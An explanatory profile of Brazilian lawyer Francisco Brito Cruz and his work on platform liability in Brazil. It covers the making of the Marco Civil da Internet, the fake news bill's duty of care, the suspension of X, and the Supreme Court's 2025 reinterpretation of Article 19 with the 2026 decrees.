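# Francisco Brito Cruz on platform and AI regulation in Brazil

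## His career and his study of how the Marco Civil was made

Francisco Brito Cruz, who also signs as Chico Brito Cruz, is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on internet regulation. He co-founded InternetLab, a law and technology research centre in São Paulo, and served as its executive director. Much of his work is about who should be held responsible for what people post online, and who decides whether a post is unlawful. In Brazil, the starting point for both questions is the Marco Civil da Internet (Law 12.965 of 2014), the country's general law on internet rights and duties. In his master's dissertation, *Direito, Democracia e Cultura Digital* (2015), he studied how Brazil wrote that law.

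He earned his law degree at the University of São Paulo in 2011 and stayed for a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy and general theory of law, according to *Francisco Carvalho de Brito Cruz*, his entry in the BrCris database of Brazilian researchers. He and a fellow student, Dennys Antonialli, founded the university's internet law group, the Núcleo de Direito, Internet e Sociedade, which he coordinated from 2012 to 2014 and again from 2016 to 2019. The two also won a prize from Google and the law school of Fundação Getúlio Vargas (FGV) in São Paulo for an essay on the disclosure of users' data. He now teaches digital law to postgraduates at the FGV school. In 2020 he published *Novo jogo, velhas regras*, a book on online election campaigns. Brazil's electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), judges disputes in this field and writes binding rules for it.

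His biographies differ on whether he still runs InternetLab. BrCris lists him as its current director, and Tech Policy Press' undated contributor page, *Chico Brito Cruz*, calls him executive director. The most recent of the three, Global Network Initiative's membership page *Francisco Brito Cruz*, lists him only as co-founder. He joined the initiative, a coalition on free expression and privacy, in 2025. He had probably stepped down by the time it wrote that page, though none of the three gives a date for his departure.

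### Who answered for a post under the 2014 law

Before the Marco Civil, Brazilian judges had no statute on platforms' liability for users' posts, and they often contradicted one another. Some state appeal courts held platforms liable regardless of fault, while the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, tended to reject that approach.

Congress dealt first with connection providers, the telephone and cable companies that sell internet access. Article 18 frees them from civil liability for what other people publish. Hardly anyone objected to this during the drafting. Brito Cruz compares holding these providers liable to blaming a telephone company for a prank call.

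Article 19 covered "application providers", the law's term for anyone who runs a service used over the internet, such as a social network or a video site. As enacted, it made a provider liable for a user's post only if a judge had specifically ordered the provider to remove the post and it had failed to do so by the deadline and within the technical limits of its service. The article's stated purpose, given in its opening words, is to secure freedom of expression and prevent censorship.

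Suppose a stranger writes on a social network that a baker in Recife poisons her customers. If the baker complains, the platform may delete the post under its own rules, but it owes her nothing if it refuses. Article 19 lets her sue in a small-claims court, which hears cases worth up to forty minimum wages. If the judge finds the post unlawful, he orders the platform to remove it, say within 48 hours. The platform is liable for the harm only if it disobeys the order, no matter how long the post was up before then.

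The stranger is liable all along, but the baker may not know who he is. To identify him, she needs a judge to order the platform to disclose the IP address (the number that identifies a connection) used for the post, and then to order the internet provider to name the customer who was using it. The law requires commercial platforms to keep these records for six months and internet providers to keep them for a year, so a complainant who takes too long can win her case without ever finding the author.

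There are two exceptions. If the stranger had posted images of the baker naked or in a private sexual act, a notice from her would be enough under Article 21. A platform that did not then promptly remove the images would have subsidiary liability, behind the person who posted them. If he had copied her cookbook, the court-order rule would not apply. Congress left copyright to a future law and, as Brito Cruz observed, did not say what standard should apply in its place.

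Part of the legal profession disliked Article 19 from the start. Renato Opice Blum, a well-known internet lawyer, told the Brazilian edition of *Rolling Stone* in 2014 that it would clog the courts, that an insult would spread everywhere before a judge could rule, and that any trial judge might find the article unconstitutional. The constitutional objection persisted, and in 2025 the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's Supreme Court, reinterpreted Article 19.

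### From a crime bill to a public consultation

The dissertation has three research questions: how officials conceived the online consultation that produced the Marco Civil, how they ran it, and what legal solutions came out of it and how Congress received them. Brito Cruz hypothesizes that the consultation offered a way around a Congress stuck on criminal law.

Since 1991, members of Congress had treated computer networks mainly as a source of new crimes. Eduardo Azeredo championed the most important bill, PL 84/1999, in the Senate. His 2006 version required users to identify themselves in person, with copies of their documents, before going online. He dropped that idea, but the text the Senate passed in 2008 still required access providers to keep records for three years and to pass reports of suspected crimes to the authorities. It also made it a crime to obtain data from a network without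 the rightful holder's permission. Opponents pointed out that this might cover quoting a newspaper on a blog, or even the temporary copies a browser makes of every page. They called the bill the "digital AI-5", after the military dictatorship's most notorious decree, and their petition against it had 160,000 signatures by December 2008.

Ronaldo Lemos, a law professor at FGV in Rio de Janeiro, had already made a counter-proposal in 2007, arguing that Brazil needed a civil law of the internet, setting out rights and duties, before a criminal one. In June 2009 President Lula attacked the Azeredo bill at a free software conference in Porto Alegre and asked the Ministry of Justice to prepare an alternative. The ministry's office for legislative affairs brought in Lemos's research centre and decided to consult the public online. The ministry's IT department estimated that building a site would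 take two and a half years, so Guilherme Almeida, the office's chief of staff, opened a blog on the Ministry of Culture's platform instead. The consultation began on 29 October 2009. People discussed themes and principles in the first phase and commented on a draft bill, article by article, in the second.

Brito Cruz does not take for granted that the earlier debate in Congress was undemocratic, since its members had been elected. None of the officials he interviewed wanted consultation to replace elected representatives, and he argues that it can complement their work. He takes from the legal sociologist José Eduardo Faria the idea that legislators who face technical and risky subjects tend to loosen their procedures and let interested groups in, partly to avoid carrying the responsibility alone. He also argues that open debate produces knowledge a parliament can use. But he cites research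 by Samuel Best and Brian Krueger suggesting that people who take part in politics online may not resemble the wider public, and notes that only about a quarter of Brazilian homes had internet access at the time. He concedes that every format favours some kinds of participant over others.

### Who took part, and what they changed

He drew on a database of the comments, on the press and academic record, and on long interviews with a few of the people who designed and ran the consultation. He counted 331 participants across the two phases: 254 citizens, 43 organisations and 34 Brazilian diplomatic missions, which sent information on foreign law at the government's request. Only 16 citizens and seven organisations took part in both phases. Activity was very uneven. Participants who made more than five contributions accounted for about three quarters of the total in the first phase and about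 four fifths in the second, and two citizens wrote 254 comments in the first and 287 in the second.

Brito Cruz found that these two enthusiasts did not decide the final wording. They distrusted almost any regulation, and the ministry did not follow them. Companies tended to send their views by e-mail or in the last days, when nobody had much time to answer. Brito Cruz reads this mainly as strategy, but allows that large organisations may take longer to agree on a position.

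The clearest effect of the consultation is on the rule that became Article 19. The ministry's first draft made a platform liable if it received a complaint and did not remove the post, an arrangement known as notice and takedown. Two legal scholars then argued it out on the site:

- Marcel Leonardi held that a platform facing possible damages would delete whatever anyone complained about, so that private companies would end up doing the work of judges. He wanted a court order first.
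- Marcelo Thompson wanted the platform to forward each complaint to the author, who could keep the post up by answering and taking full responsibility for it. Many authors would not bother, he reasoned, and plenty of unlawful material would disappear without a lawsuit. Requiring a judge every time would be slow and would flood the courts.

In the middle of the second phase, the ministry replaced its text with Leonardi's rule. Almeida told Brito Cruz that the debate had run for 25 days on one option and that reversing the draft was a way to draw out arguments on the other side. Whatever the motive, the new rule stayed. This is good evidence that participation changed the law, because the record shows the old draft, then the argument, then the new draft. But it is evidence that one expert's reasoning had influence, not that public opinion did. Almeida said that "at no point did we give up our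 prerogative to write", and the ministry chose whose reasoning to adopt.

### What Congress did with the bill

The government sent the text to the Chamber of Deputies in 2011 as PL 2126/2011. The rapporteur, Alessandro Molon, held hearings in six state capitals and put the bill online for comment again, but the bill then stalled. Telephone companies opposed network neutrality, the rule that operators must treat all data traffic alike. Broadcasters wanted copyright out of Article 19. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure of mass surveillance by the United States, including spying on President Dilma Rousseff and the state oil company Petrobras, broke the deadlock. Rousseff gave the bill constitutional urgency, which blocks other business in the chamber if it does not vote within 45 days. She signed the law in April 2014.

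| Subject | Bill sent to Congress, 2011 | Law as enacted, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' posts | Platform liable only after disobeying a court order | Same rule, with exceptions for copyright and intimate images |
| Records of activity on platforms | Platforms could choose whether to keep them | Commercial platforms must keep them for six months |
| Personal data | Loose duties to inform users and obtain consent | Use limited to stated and lawful purposes; express consent; right to deletion |
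| Foreign companies | No specific rule | Brazilian law applies to data collected in Brazil |
| Network neutrality | Equal treatment of traffic | Kept, with small changes |

Each change had identifiable backers. The broadcaster Globo and the Ministry of Culture pressed for the copyright exception. Article 21 followed a national outcry over the suicides of two girls after intimate images of them circulated. Six parties, backed by the Federal Police, would vote for the bill only if it made record-keeping compulsory. Civil liberties groups had opposed this requirement since the consultation and protested against it at the signing ceremony. Congress also added fines of up to a tenth of a company's Brazilian revenue for breaches of the data rules, but did not name an agency to impose them. Brito Cruz noticed the omission immediately and doubted that the consumer protection office, the natural candidate,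 had the staff or the budget. Brazil later created a data protection authority, the ANPD, which in 2026 also gained the power to supervise platforms' duties.

### How far participation shaped the law

Brito Cruz concludes that the evidence supports his hypothesis. The consultation united opponents of the Azeredo bill around a proposal of their own, gave the government an argument based on legitimacy, and shifted debate in Congress from crimes to rights. The cybercrime law that Congress passed in 2012 kept only four of the Azeredo bill's 23 articles. He calls the success relative, and he argues that the consultation was part of a political effort that began with the activists' campaign, rather than a spontaneous opening by the government.

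The sequence of events fits this account but doesn't prove that the consultation was the cause. He himself reports that the government's allies in Congress were holding back Azeredo's crime bill at the same time, and that the Marco Civil stalled for two years until Snowden's leaks. A government that disliked the crime bill might have stopped it without an online consultation. His sources are also one-sided. He interviewed organisers but no participants, activists or company representatives, whose views he took from public statements and other people's interviews. He built the comment database with Daniel Arbix, who was the legislative office's chief of staff when the project began and was also one of his interviewees. Officials' memories of their own intentions are harder for other researchers to check than the comments, which are public and can be counted again.

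Other work on the same events differs in emphasis. Juliana Nolasco's 2014 master's dissertation at FGV asked how internet regulation reached the political agenda. She identified Lemos as the entrepreneur behind the idea, which gives more credit to one well-placed academic and less to the consultation. Ana Carolina Papp, a journalist who reconstructed the negotiations in a 2014 graduation project, recorded Lemos's view that the bill had virtually no chance of passing until its supporters struck a deal over copyright. Brito Cruz draws on both works. Together, they suggest that the consultation did much to set the terms of the law, while bargaining among companies, parties and the police determined what was needed to pass it.

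Brito Cruz declines to call the work a case study because he does not mean to generalise from it. He says that without comparable figures from other consultations, he cannot tell whether 331 participants is a lot or a few, or whether this ministry listened better than another would have. He adds that counting the words citizens got into the statute would not settle the matter either. He leaves the question of whether the rules would work as their supporters had promised for research on the law in force.

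## Advice to legislators on the fake news bill and a duty of care

In 2020 Congress took up PL 2630/2020, which became known as the fake news bill. It would have given platforms duties that applied without a judge's order under Article 19. The Senate passed it within two months, but the Chamber of Deputies never voted on the text. Brito Cruz had testified to Congress's inquiry into disinformation, CPMI Fake News, in November 2019, and he raised concerns about the bill in 2020 as director of InternetLab. In 2025 he co-wrote two policy briefs on the bill's most ambitious idea, a duty of care. This is a legal duty on platforms to act diligently to prevent or reduce harm, judged by their overall systems and not by single posts.

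### The Senate text of 2020

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced the bill on 13 May 2020, and the Senate approved it on 30 June. Congresso em Foco reported that the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, wanted the rules in force before that year's election campaign. Companies and digital rights groups objected to a vote on such a complex bill while the pandemic had suspended the committees' technical work. InternetLab (2022) called the discussion "speedy" in its yearbook for 2020.

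The Senate text dealt mainly with accounts and behaviour. It covered social networks and messaging services with more than two million users (Falavigno and Kuhn, 2024, *O lobbying no PL das fake news*). It required platforms to ban accounts that impersonated other people to deceive the public, label paid content and publish reports on their moderation every three months. If someone reported an account as fake or automated, the platform would have to ask the account holder for an identity document.

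Article 10, the most contentious provision, required messaging services to keep records of mass forwarding for three months. A message counted as mass-forwarded if more than five users sent it to groups or lists within fifteen days. The records would show who had forwarded a message, but not its content. Laura Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, told the Chamber that criminals would get around the rule while the whole population came under suspicion.

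According to the journalist Eugênio Bucci's newspaper column *Enganos e desenganos na lei das 'fake news'* (2020), Brito Cruz also saw privacy risks in the bill's Article 7, on identifying users, and especially in Article 10. The column doesn't give Brito Cruz's reasons, and its call to rewrite both articles is Bucci's own.

The Senate text had no duty of care. The second of the two briefs, *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil* (2025), which Brito Cruz wrote with Costa and two others, attributes the omission partly to pressure from civil society. It cites *Estratégias de proteção do debate democrático na internet* (2020), a paper he wrote at InternetLab with Heloisa Massaro and Nathalie Fragoso. The argument was that if a government body enforced duties about content, the government of the day, then Jair Bolsonaro's, would influence how it used them. In September 2021 Bolsonaro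 issued a decree that stopped social networks from removing posts or accounts without a "just cause" listed in the law. The brief treats this as proof that the fear was justified. Costa and colleagues were writing five years after the 2020 debate, and one of them had taken part in it, but the episode helps explain why they insist so much on a regulator independent of the government.

### The failed push for a vote

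The Chamber's rapporteur, Orlando Silva, presented a new version in March 2022 that dropped the duty to keep forwarding records. A motion to fast-track the bill fell eight votes short the next month, and the bill then stalled through the presidential election.

The attack on Brasília's government buildings on 8 January 2023 revived the bill. President Lula's new government favoured regulation and in April sent the Chamber a draft of 59 articles, according to a note by the Brasília law school IDP (2023). Silva responded with a version of 66 articles. On 25 April the deputies approved urgent treatment for the bill, which cleared the way for a vote the following week.

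The platforms campaigned openly against the bill. Google put a line on its home page warning that it could increase confusion about what was true or false in Brazil. Telegram sent all its users a message saying that the bill would end freedom of expression, and Meta compared the bill's provisions to surveillance under undemocratic regimes. On 2 May the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, postponed the vote. He shelved the bill in April 2024 and set up a new working group.

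Falavigno and Kuhn conclude that lobbying by the platforms changed and delayed the bill. Deputies filed 46 amendments on the day of the planned vote, which suggests that lobbying contributed to the delay. The evidence that it changed the wording is weaker, because Falavigno and Kuhn compare the Senate's text with a revision from March 2022, a year before the campaign. Privacy scholars had also wanted some of the same changes, above all the end of record-keeping. The companies were not the only opponents. FGV ECMI's *Big Tech positioning boosts favorable participation to the Fake News Bill* found that the Bolsonarist right and supporters of the Lava Jato corruption investigation together produced about 73% of the Twitter interactions on the bill, mostly about censorship. Brito Cruz and his co-authors blame resistance from the opposition in a polarised Congress.

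### How the 2023 duty of care would have worked

The government had suggested the duty of care, drawing on the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. In the May 2023 text it worked together with other duties:

1. The bill listed types of content that were already crimes, including attempted coups, terrorism, incitement to suicide, crimes against children, discrimination and violence against women. Platforms had to take preventive and corrective action against them.
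2. Each platform had to assess the risks that came from its own design, including its recommendation algorithms, and reduce them. These "systemic risks" included the spread of the listed crimes, but also harm to free expression, public health and elections.
3. It had to publish transparency reports. These would show how many people rule-breaking posts had reached, how many posts the platform had removed and how many of those decisions it had reversed.
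4. The authorities would judge compliance from the risk assessments, the reports and the way the platform handled notices and complaints.
5. They could punish a platform for inadequate efforts overall, but not for an isolated illegal post.

Suppose videos encouraging self-harm spread among teenagers on a video site. Under Article 19 as enacted, a parent would have to sue over a particular video. Under the duty of care, the site would have to check whether its recommendations were pushing such videos to teenagers, and change the recommendations if so. It would not be in breach if it did this competently but missed one video, though it might be if it never checked, even if it obeyed every court order.

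The bill would also change when platforms had to pay damages. They would share liability for harm from posts they had distributed as paid advertising. They would also face liability for users' posts under a "security protocol", which the regulator could activate when a systemic risk was imminent or a platform had been negligent.

Days before the urgency vote, *PL das Fake News na regulação da internet* (Coutinho and Kira, 2023) listed an independent regulator among the bill's features. But the text that nearly went to a vote in May did not say who the regulator was, and it left the body's design and methods of supervision open. This was a serious gap, since both the security protocol and the judgement of a platform's overall conduct depended on the regulator.

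Brito Cruz's fullest account of the May 2023 text, written with Costa and colleagues, dates from two years after the failed vote. They regard the bill as the most important step in Brazil's debate on regulating platforms, but criticise it as a hybrid. Its drafters, unsure which route to take, created both duties for a regulator to enforce and new exceptions to Article 19 for courts to apply. Parliament's reluctance to name a regulator made the ambiguity worse.

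### What the 2024 workshop can show

The first of the two briefs came out in January 2025, before the Supreme Court reinterpreted Article 19 that June. In *Duty of care and regulation of digital platforms*, Brito Cruz, Kira and Hartmann (2025) report on a November 2024 workshop in São Paulo with 28 participants from government, universities, companies and civil society. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

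Most of the opinions in this brief therefore belong to unnamed participants, and nobody can tell which of them Brito Cruz shares. The organisers chose people already close to the debate and do not say how many held each view. The authors speak for themselves mainly in the explanatory boxes, in a few comments on the discussion and in the closing section. In the Portuguese edition, *Dever de cuidado e regulação de plataformas digitais* (2025), they announce five closing points but list four:

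- a legal update that makes platforms assess and reduce risks;
- further legal work on the duty of care as an administrative duty;
- the design of the regulator;
- ways for the public to take part.

The English edition lists the same four without giving a total. The count of five is probably a mistake, because the summaries in both languages also list four.

### Pablo Marçal's replacement accounts

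The workshop took place just after Brazil's municipal elections, and its best example came from the race for mayor of São Paulo. Pablo Marçal, an influencer and life coach, used his large online following to come close to the second round. Courts repeatedly ordered his profile removed, but each time he could start again with a new account. Brito Cruz and colleagues write that his third account gained nearly a million followers in two hours, though the headline of the news story they cite says 800,000.

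An order to remove an account leaves in place its audience, which can move to a new account faster than a judge can rule, and the recommendation system that may help people find the new one. The brief uses the case to argue that platforms need preventive measures that go beyond liability for individual posts.

The example is better evidence against the old remedy than for the new one. Many of those followers may have looked for Marçal because the removals were in the news, and no change to an algorithm would have stopped them. A duty to keep him off the platform would also have silenced a candidate during a campaign. The 2023 bill treated risks to elections as systemic, so a platform would have had to plan for such a case, but the brief does not describe an adequate plan.

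### Civil liability and administrative duties

Under civil liability, someone who has been harmed sues, and a court decides whether the platform must pay compensation. Under an administrative duty, a regulator checks whether the platform has taken the required precautions, even before anyone has been harmed, and can penalise it if it hasn't. Participants disagreed about which of these a Brazilian duty of care should be. Some doubted that *dever de cuidado*, the literal translation, was the right term in Brazilian law. The authors conclude by asking legal scholars and courts to develop the administrative side.

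Costa and colleagues review 58 works of Brazilian legal scholarship and add their own argument, which separates obligations of result from obligations of means. A manufacturer whose defective product injures a customer has failed in an obligation of result and owes compensation however careful it was. Anti-corruption law mostly imposes obligations of means, so a company must run a serious programme to prevent bribery but does not have to guarantee that no employee ever pays a bribe. Costa and colleagues want platforms to have obligations of means, under an independent and specialised regulator, while lawsuits over individual harm continue. In their view, Congress should write clear and specific rules in advance and keep the logic of individual compensation out of them. The executive would have to act first, because only it can propose creating or designating a regulator.

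Workshop participants wanted the duties to vary with a platform's type, size and risks, because identical rules would be hard on smaller firms and might protect large platforms from competition. They also broadly agreed that a regulator needs technical expertise and independence from both government and business, but they were less sure which body could fill the role. They described the ANPD, the data protection authority, as still under construction, and pointed out that Anatel, the telecommunications agency, had no expertise in content moderation. Some preferred to strengthen existing bodies, such as the competition authority and public prosecutors. Brazil eventually chose the ANPD.

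Several participants also asked for public consultations and hearings, and cited Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, which brings together government, companies, academics and civil society. The brief calls civil society's participation essential but does not discuss the uneven participation that Brito Cruz had found in the Marco Civil consultation.

### Objections and replies

One participant argued that a new regulator would add bureaucracy and duplicate work that courts or existing agencies could do. The authors reply that this confuses civil liability, which belongs to the courts, with administrative liability, which needs a regulator. This answers the objection about courts well, because a judge deciding a claim for damages doesn't review a platform's whole moderation system. But it doesn't address overlap among agencies, and the authors report conflict among existing authorities over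 who should do what. Other participants doubted that Congress would create a regulator, and some preferred to focus on measures that could pass.

The fear of over-removal goes back to Marcel Leonardi's argument, in the Marco Civil consultation, for requiring a court order. Some workshop participants expected vague new duties to make platforms delete too much. The 2023 design partly addresses this concern, because a platform that isn't penalized for each illegal post it misses has less reason to delete every doubtful one. It could still delete in bulk to impress a regulator, so much depends on whether the regulator also counts wrongful removals. The bill gave the regulator some basis for counting them, because it treated harm to free expression as a systemic risk and required figures on reversed decisions. But the security protocol gave platforms more reason to delete too much, because it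 brought back liability for users' posts during crises, when platforms would be most nervous.

The hardest objection to answer is that the duty is vague. Participants worried that nobody knew what it required and that judges would fill in the details differently. Costa and colleagues largely accept this. They find that bills on the subject often lack clear limits, and that Brazilian courts have tended to create duties of care case by case, which has reduced legal certainty. They recommend more precise legislation but leave much of the detail to Congress.

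Congress was debating this question in the month their brief appeared. Jadyel Alencar, the rapporteur of a bill to protect children online (PL 2628/2022), proposed deleting the words "duty of care". He argued that the bill did not define them, and that broad readings could force platforms into disproportionate measures such as monitoring. Strickland, Grecchi and Correia (2025) reported in *Motta agiliza PL contra adultização* that the government's allies wanted to keep the phrase. The Senate gave final approval to Alencar's version on 27 August 2025, with some changes of wording, according to Itabira Online.

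## Commentary on the Supreme Court and platform liability

The STF changed the rules on platform liability while Congress was still debating them. Brito Cruz has commented on the court in a co-written article on the suspension of the social network X, in the August 2025 brief on the duty of care, and in remarks to a reporter in May 2026.

### The suspension of X

On 7 August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to remove seven accounts. He was leading the court's inquiries into attacks on its justices and on Brazilian democracy, and he held that people were using the accounts to intimidate a federal officer. X refused, and fines rose to $26,000 a day. The court froze the accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that X's owner, Elon Musk, also controls. When Moraes ordered the arrest of X's legal representative, Musk closed the company's operations in Brazil. On 30 August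 Moraes ordered the whole platform blocked, and a panel of the court soon confirmed the order. He lifted the block on 8 October, after X had removed the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais in fines.

In *X vs. Brazil*, Jost and Brito Cruz (2024) see open questions about whether platforms must obey orders they dislike, how far a state can enforce its law through internet infrastructure, and whether the court's conduct was transparent and lawful. Iná Jost is InternetLab's head of research.

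They agree with the court that X had to obey its orders. They argue that no other measure could have enforced those orders, and that if a company may choose which orders to follow, every order is at risk. They base this on X's refusal to suspend the accounts and treat its lack of a representative as secondary. The original Article 19 would not have helped X, since a judge had already ordered the removals. But they concede that parts of the case remain under seal, which makes it hard to check their claim that nothing milder would have worked.

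The block was difficult to carry out. Anatel, the telecommunications agency, had to reach a vast number of internet providers, and X briefly reappeared in September after it hired the network company Cloudflare. Starlink first said it would not block X, then reversed its position the next day. Jost and Brito Cruz call the freezing of Starlink's money controversial, but think this initial refusal strengthened Moraes's argument that X and Starlink formed a single economic group.

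They are much more critical of the court's procedure:

- Secret proceedings and indefinite suspensions of profiles weaken due process, and with it the court's claim to be defending democracy.
- The court held that X could not appeal on behalf of its users. Some users cannot defend their own rights, so the platform may be the only party able to object.
- Moraes's original order to block VPN applications, which hide a user's location, went much too far. He withdrew that part but still told the Federal Police to look for people evading the block.

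### Two old disputes and a new reading of Article 19

In June 2025 the Supreme Court (STF) ruled on platforms' liability for users' content that no judge has ordered them to remove. The ruling decided two appeals together, Themes 533 and 987, and binds the lower courts. STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025) sets out the facts. In Theme 987, someone created a fake Facebook profile in the name of a woman who had no account and used it to insult people. Facebook ignored her report but deleted the profile when a judge ordered it to. An appeal court still awarded her damages, and Facebook argued that it owed nothing under Article 19. In Theme 533, which predates the Marco Civil, users of the social network Orkut set up a community to mock a teacher as "ugly" and "unbearable". She asked Orkut to delete it, but Orkut refused until a court intervened.

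The court voted eight to three to declare Article 19 partially unconstitutional. It called the defect "progressive", meaning that a rule may be adequate when Congress passes it but later fail to protect constitutional rights because circumstances have changed. Brito Cruz explained the idea in Courthouse News' *Brazil gives data agency power to enforce Supreme Court’s Big Tech ruling* as "almost as if the Marco Civil had been born with sufficient protection". The quote doesn't show whether he finds the court's reasoning persuasive.

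The Court's reasoning depends on a view of rights that Brazil shares with Germany. As the human rights scholar Joan Barata explains in *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform Liability* (2025), the state must protect people from rights violations by others as well as refrain from violating rights itself. A law that protects too little can therefore be unconstitutional. One of the two rapporteurs held that Article 19 ranked free expression too far above other rights. Costa and colleagues find this argument similar to the one Marcelo Thompson made when he opposed the court-order rule during the drafting of the Marco Civil.

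The court left the text of Article 19 in place and changed how judges must read it until Congress passes a new law. It adjusted the rules in June 2026, after parties filed motions for clarification. TRF6's *Informativo N. 074/2026* (2026), a federal appeal court's bulletin, prints the final version.

| Kind of content | When a platform is liable (June 2025) | Change in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most crimes and unlawful acts; accounts reported as fake | It does not remove the content after a private notice | Joint liability with the author, but none if careful review leaves reasonable doubt about illegality |
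| Defamation and other offences against honour | It disobeys a court order | Covers civil wrongs as well as crimes |
| Paid or boosted posts; artificial distribution, such as by bots | Even without notice, unless it proves it acted diligently and in reasonable time | "Presumption of responsibility" becomes a rebuttable presumption of fault |
| Listed serious crimes in mass circulation | Systemic failure | Platform or author may ask a judge to prevent removal |
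| Private messages, e-mail and closed video meetings | It disobeys a court order | Extends to other services that do not interfere in the flow of information |

Election content stays under electoral law and the TSE's rules.

### A defamatory post and a trafficking advertisement

A baker in Recife whom a stranger accuses of poisoning her customers still needs a court order to have the post removed. But if she wins and other people copy the accusation, every social network must remove identical posts once notified, and she doesn't have to sue again. If the stranger had posted from a fake profile in her name, notice about the profile would have been enough without a court order. The woman in the Facebook case would therefore have a stronger claim today, while the teacher in the Orkut case would still need a court order.

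Now suppose a fake job advertisement, posted free of charge, recruits women for a human trafficking ring. Trafficking is on the court's closed list of serious crimes, along with terrorism, attacks on democracy, incitement to suicide or self-harm, discrimination, crimes against women, and sexual crimes against children and other vulnerable people. The rules work in this order:

1. The platform must already have adequate measures to prevent or remove such posts. The court defines adequate measures as those that, given the state of the art, offer the highest level of security for that type of service.
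2. If one advertisement gets through, this alone does not amount to systemic failure.
3. Once someone notifies the platform, the ordinary notice rule applies. If the platform leaves the advertisement up without a reasonable doubt about its illegality, a victim can claim the full damages from the platform, without first pursuing the recruiter.
4. If such advertisements circulate widely because the platform lacked adequate measures, it can be liable without any notice or court order.
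5. If the platform deletes a genuine job offer by mistake, the employer can ask a judge to restore it, but the platform will not have to pay compensation.

The last rule gives platforms a reason to delete too much. For listed crimes, a platform risks damages if it leaves an illegal post up but owes nothing if it removes a lawful one. In 2026 the court added the option of asking a judge to prevent a removal, but this offsets the problem only slightly, because most users learn that their post was removed after it has happened. The option does let a platform go to court to keep a user's post online, which is close to what Jost and Brito Cruz wanted in 2024. The new rule is about civil liability and does not overturn the decision against X.

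### How others judged the ruling

In their brief, Costa and colleagues, including Brito Cruz, called the ruling a significant advance because it linked the duty of care to systemic failure. They thought its main gap was that it put nobody in charge of supervising the platforms. The justices had proposed six options: the National Council of Justice (Dias Toffoli), the prosecutor general's office (Flávio Dino), Anatel (Moraes), the ANPD (Gilmar Mendes), a body representing several sectors (Luís Roberto Barroso) and self-regulation (Cristiano Zanin). Costa and colleagues argued that Congress should decide. They also pointed out that the court contradicted itself on online marketplaces by placing them under the consumer code, which imposes liability regardless of fault, while saying that nothing in its ruling creates such liability. The 2026 text keeps both statements.

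Two InternetLab researchers were more worried. In *From Shield to Scrutiny*, Massaro and Reis (2025) accept that Article 19 had become insufficient but doubt that notice and takedown is the remedy. "Unlawful acts" is a broad category that thousands of judges may read differently, so platforms will tend to delete anything risky, including posts about drug policy or reproductive rights. One judge might find systemic failure in ten posts and another only in hundreds. The same rules also cover blogs, forums and volunteer-run encyclopedias, which can't afford a large platform's lawyers. But Massaro and Reis welcome the decision to keep the court-order requirement for defamation, because most of the lawsuits that a Brazilian monitoring project classes as harassment of journalists rely on defamation claims. They also regard the outcome as a middle course, since Toffoli had proposed strict liability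 for a wide range of content.

Barata goes further and objects to private companies deciding, under threat of damages, which political speech amounts to praise for a coup. He would have preferred duties concerning platforms' procedures, overseen by a regulator independent of both government and industry. Part of his account rests on Justice Luiz Fux's opinion, which allowed a private notice to trigger liability for offences against honour. The court's final rules did not, so his warning about over-removal applies less to defamation than to the listed crimes.

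In *Between Courts and Congress*, written before the ruling, Hartmann and Kira (2025) predicted that any ruling would leave gaps. They argued, as in the two briefs they wrote with Brito Cruz, that liability for individual posts is not enough, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

### The 2026 decrees and the data protection authority

President Lula signed two decrees on 20 May 2026. One sets out platforms' duties under the ruling and gives the ANPD power to regulate, supervise and investigate them. The other protects women online and, according to the law firm BMA, shortens removal deadlines and restricts the use of AI in intimate content. The decrees took effect on 20 July.

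Courthouse News interviewed Brito Cruz, now a law professor at IDP, that week. He said the government was trying to answer questions the court had left open, including how to define systemic failure and what a valid private notice must contain. He singled out the ANPD's power to set parameters for applying the rules: "If there is one major new development, this is it." He added that the agency should not replace judges in deciding civil liability, but that its technical parameters may guide the analysis of systemic failures.

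In the case of the trafficking advertisements, the ANPD could set standards for detecting them and investigate a platform that ignored the standards, even if no victim had come forward. A victim who wanted compensation would still go to court, where the judge could use the standards to assess the platform's conduct. This continues the two briefs' argument for keeping civil liability separate from administrative supervision. The August 2025 brief had said it was unclear whether judges or a future regulator would determine a systemic failure. On civil liability, he now clearly favours judges. That only partly answers Massaro and Reis, because two judges could read the same standard differently.

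The arrangement differs from the bill he and his co-authors had recommended, which would let Congress create or designate the regulator. He told Courthouse News that a future president could change or undo part of the rules by decree. This may imply that he prefers a statute, but the article does not quote him saying so. It paraphrases most of his remarks, which were a first reaction.

Other specialists quoted in the same report broadly agreed with him about the agency's role. Rony Vainzof, a technology lawyer, said the ANPD should not judge whether individual posts are lawful, and the agency said it would assess platforms' systemic conduct. Fabrício Polido, another lawyer, thought the central issue was whether the agency could build the technical capacity. The ANPD already supervises data protection and the new law on children online. The columnist Paulo Rená was more pragmatic in *O Tecnobrega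 da regulação de plataformas* (2026), calling the ANPD the best arbiter available for now, given Congress's deliberate inaction.

Coutinho (2026), in *STF deve dar sinalização final sobre Marco Civil*, reported that Samara Castro, chief of staff at the presidency's communications office, denied that the decrees created new obligations. She said they only adapted existing rules to the court's reading. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the decrees' deadlines for removing content that harms women, since the court's ruling sets no such deadlines.

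### The motions for clarification and his expectations

The court decided the motions on 17 June 2026. Coutinho (2026) reported in *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras* that the justices approved the final text unanimously and made it final at once. Platforms had 60 days to put the duty of care into practice.

Brito Cruz had said that the open questions might persist until case law resolved them, depending on the court's answer. They did persist, as the court left the definition of systemic failure unchanged. It also declined to set detailed requirements for notices or deadlines for removal, according to Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers' liability* (2026). The law firm expects interpretations to differ and courts and regulators to have more work.

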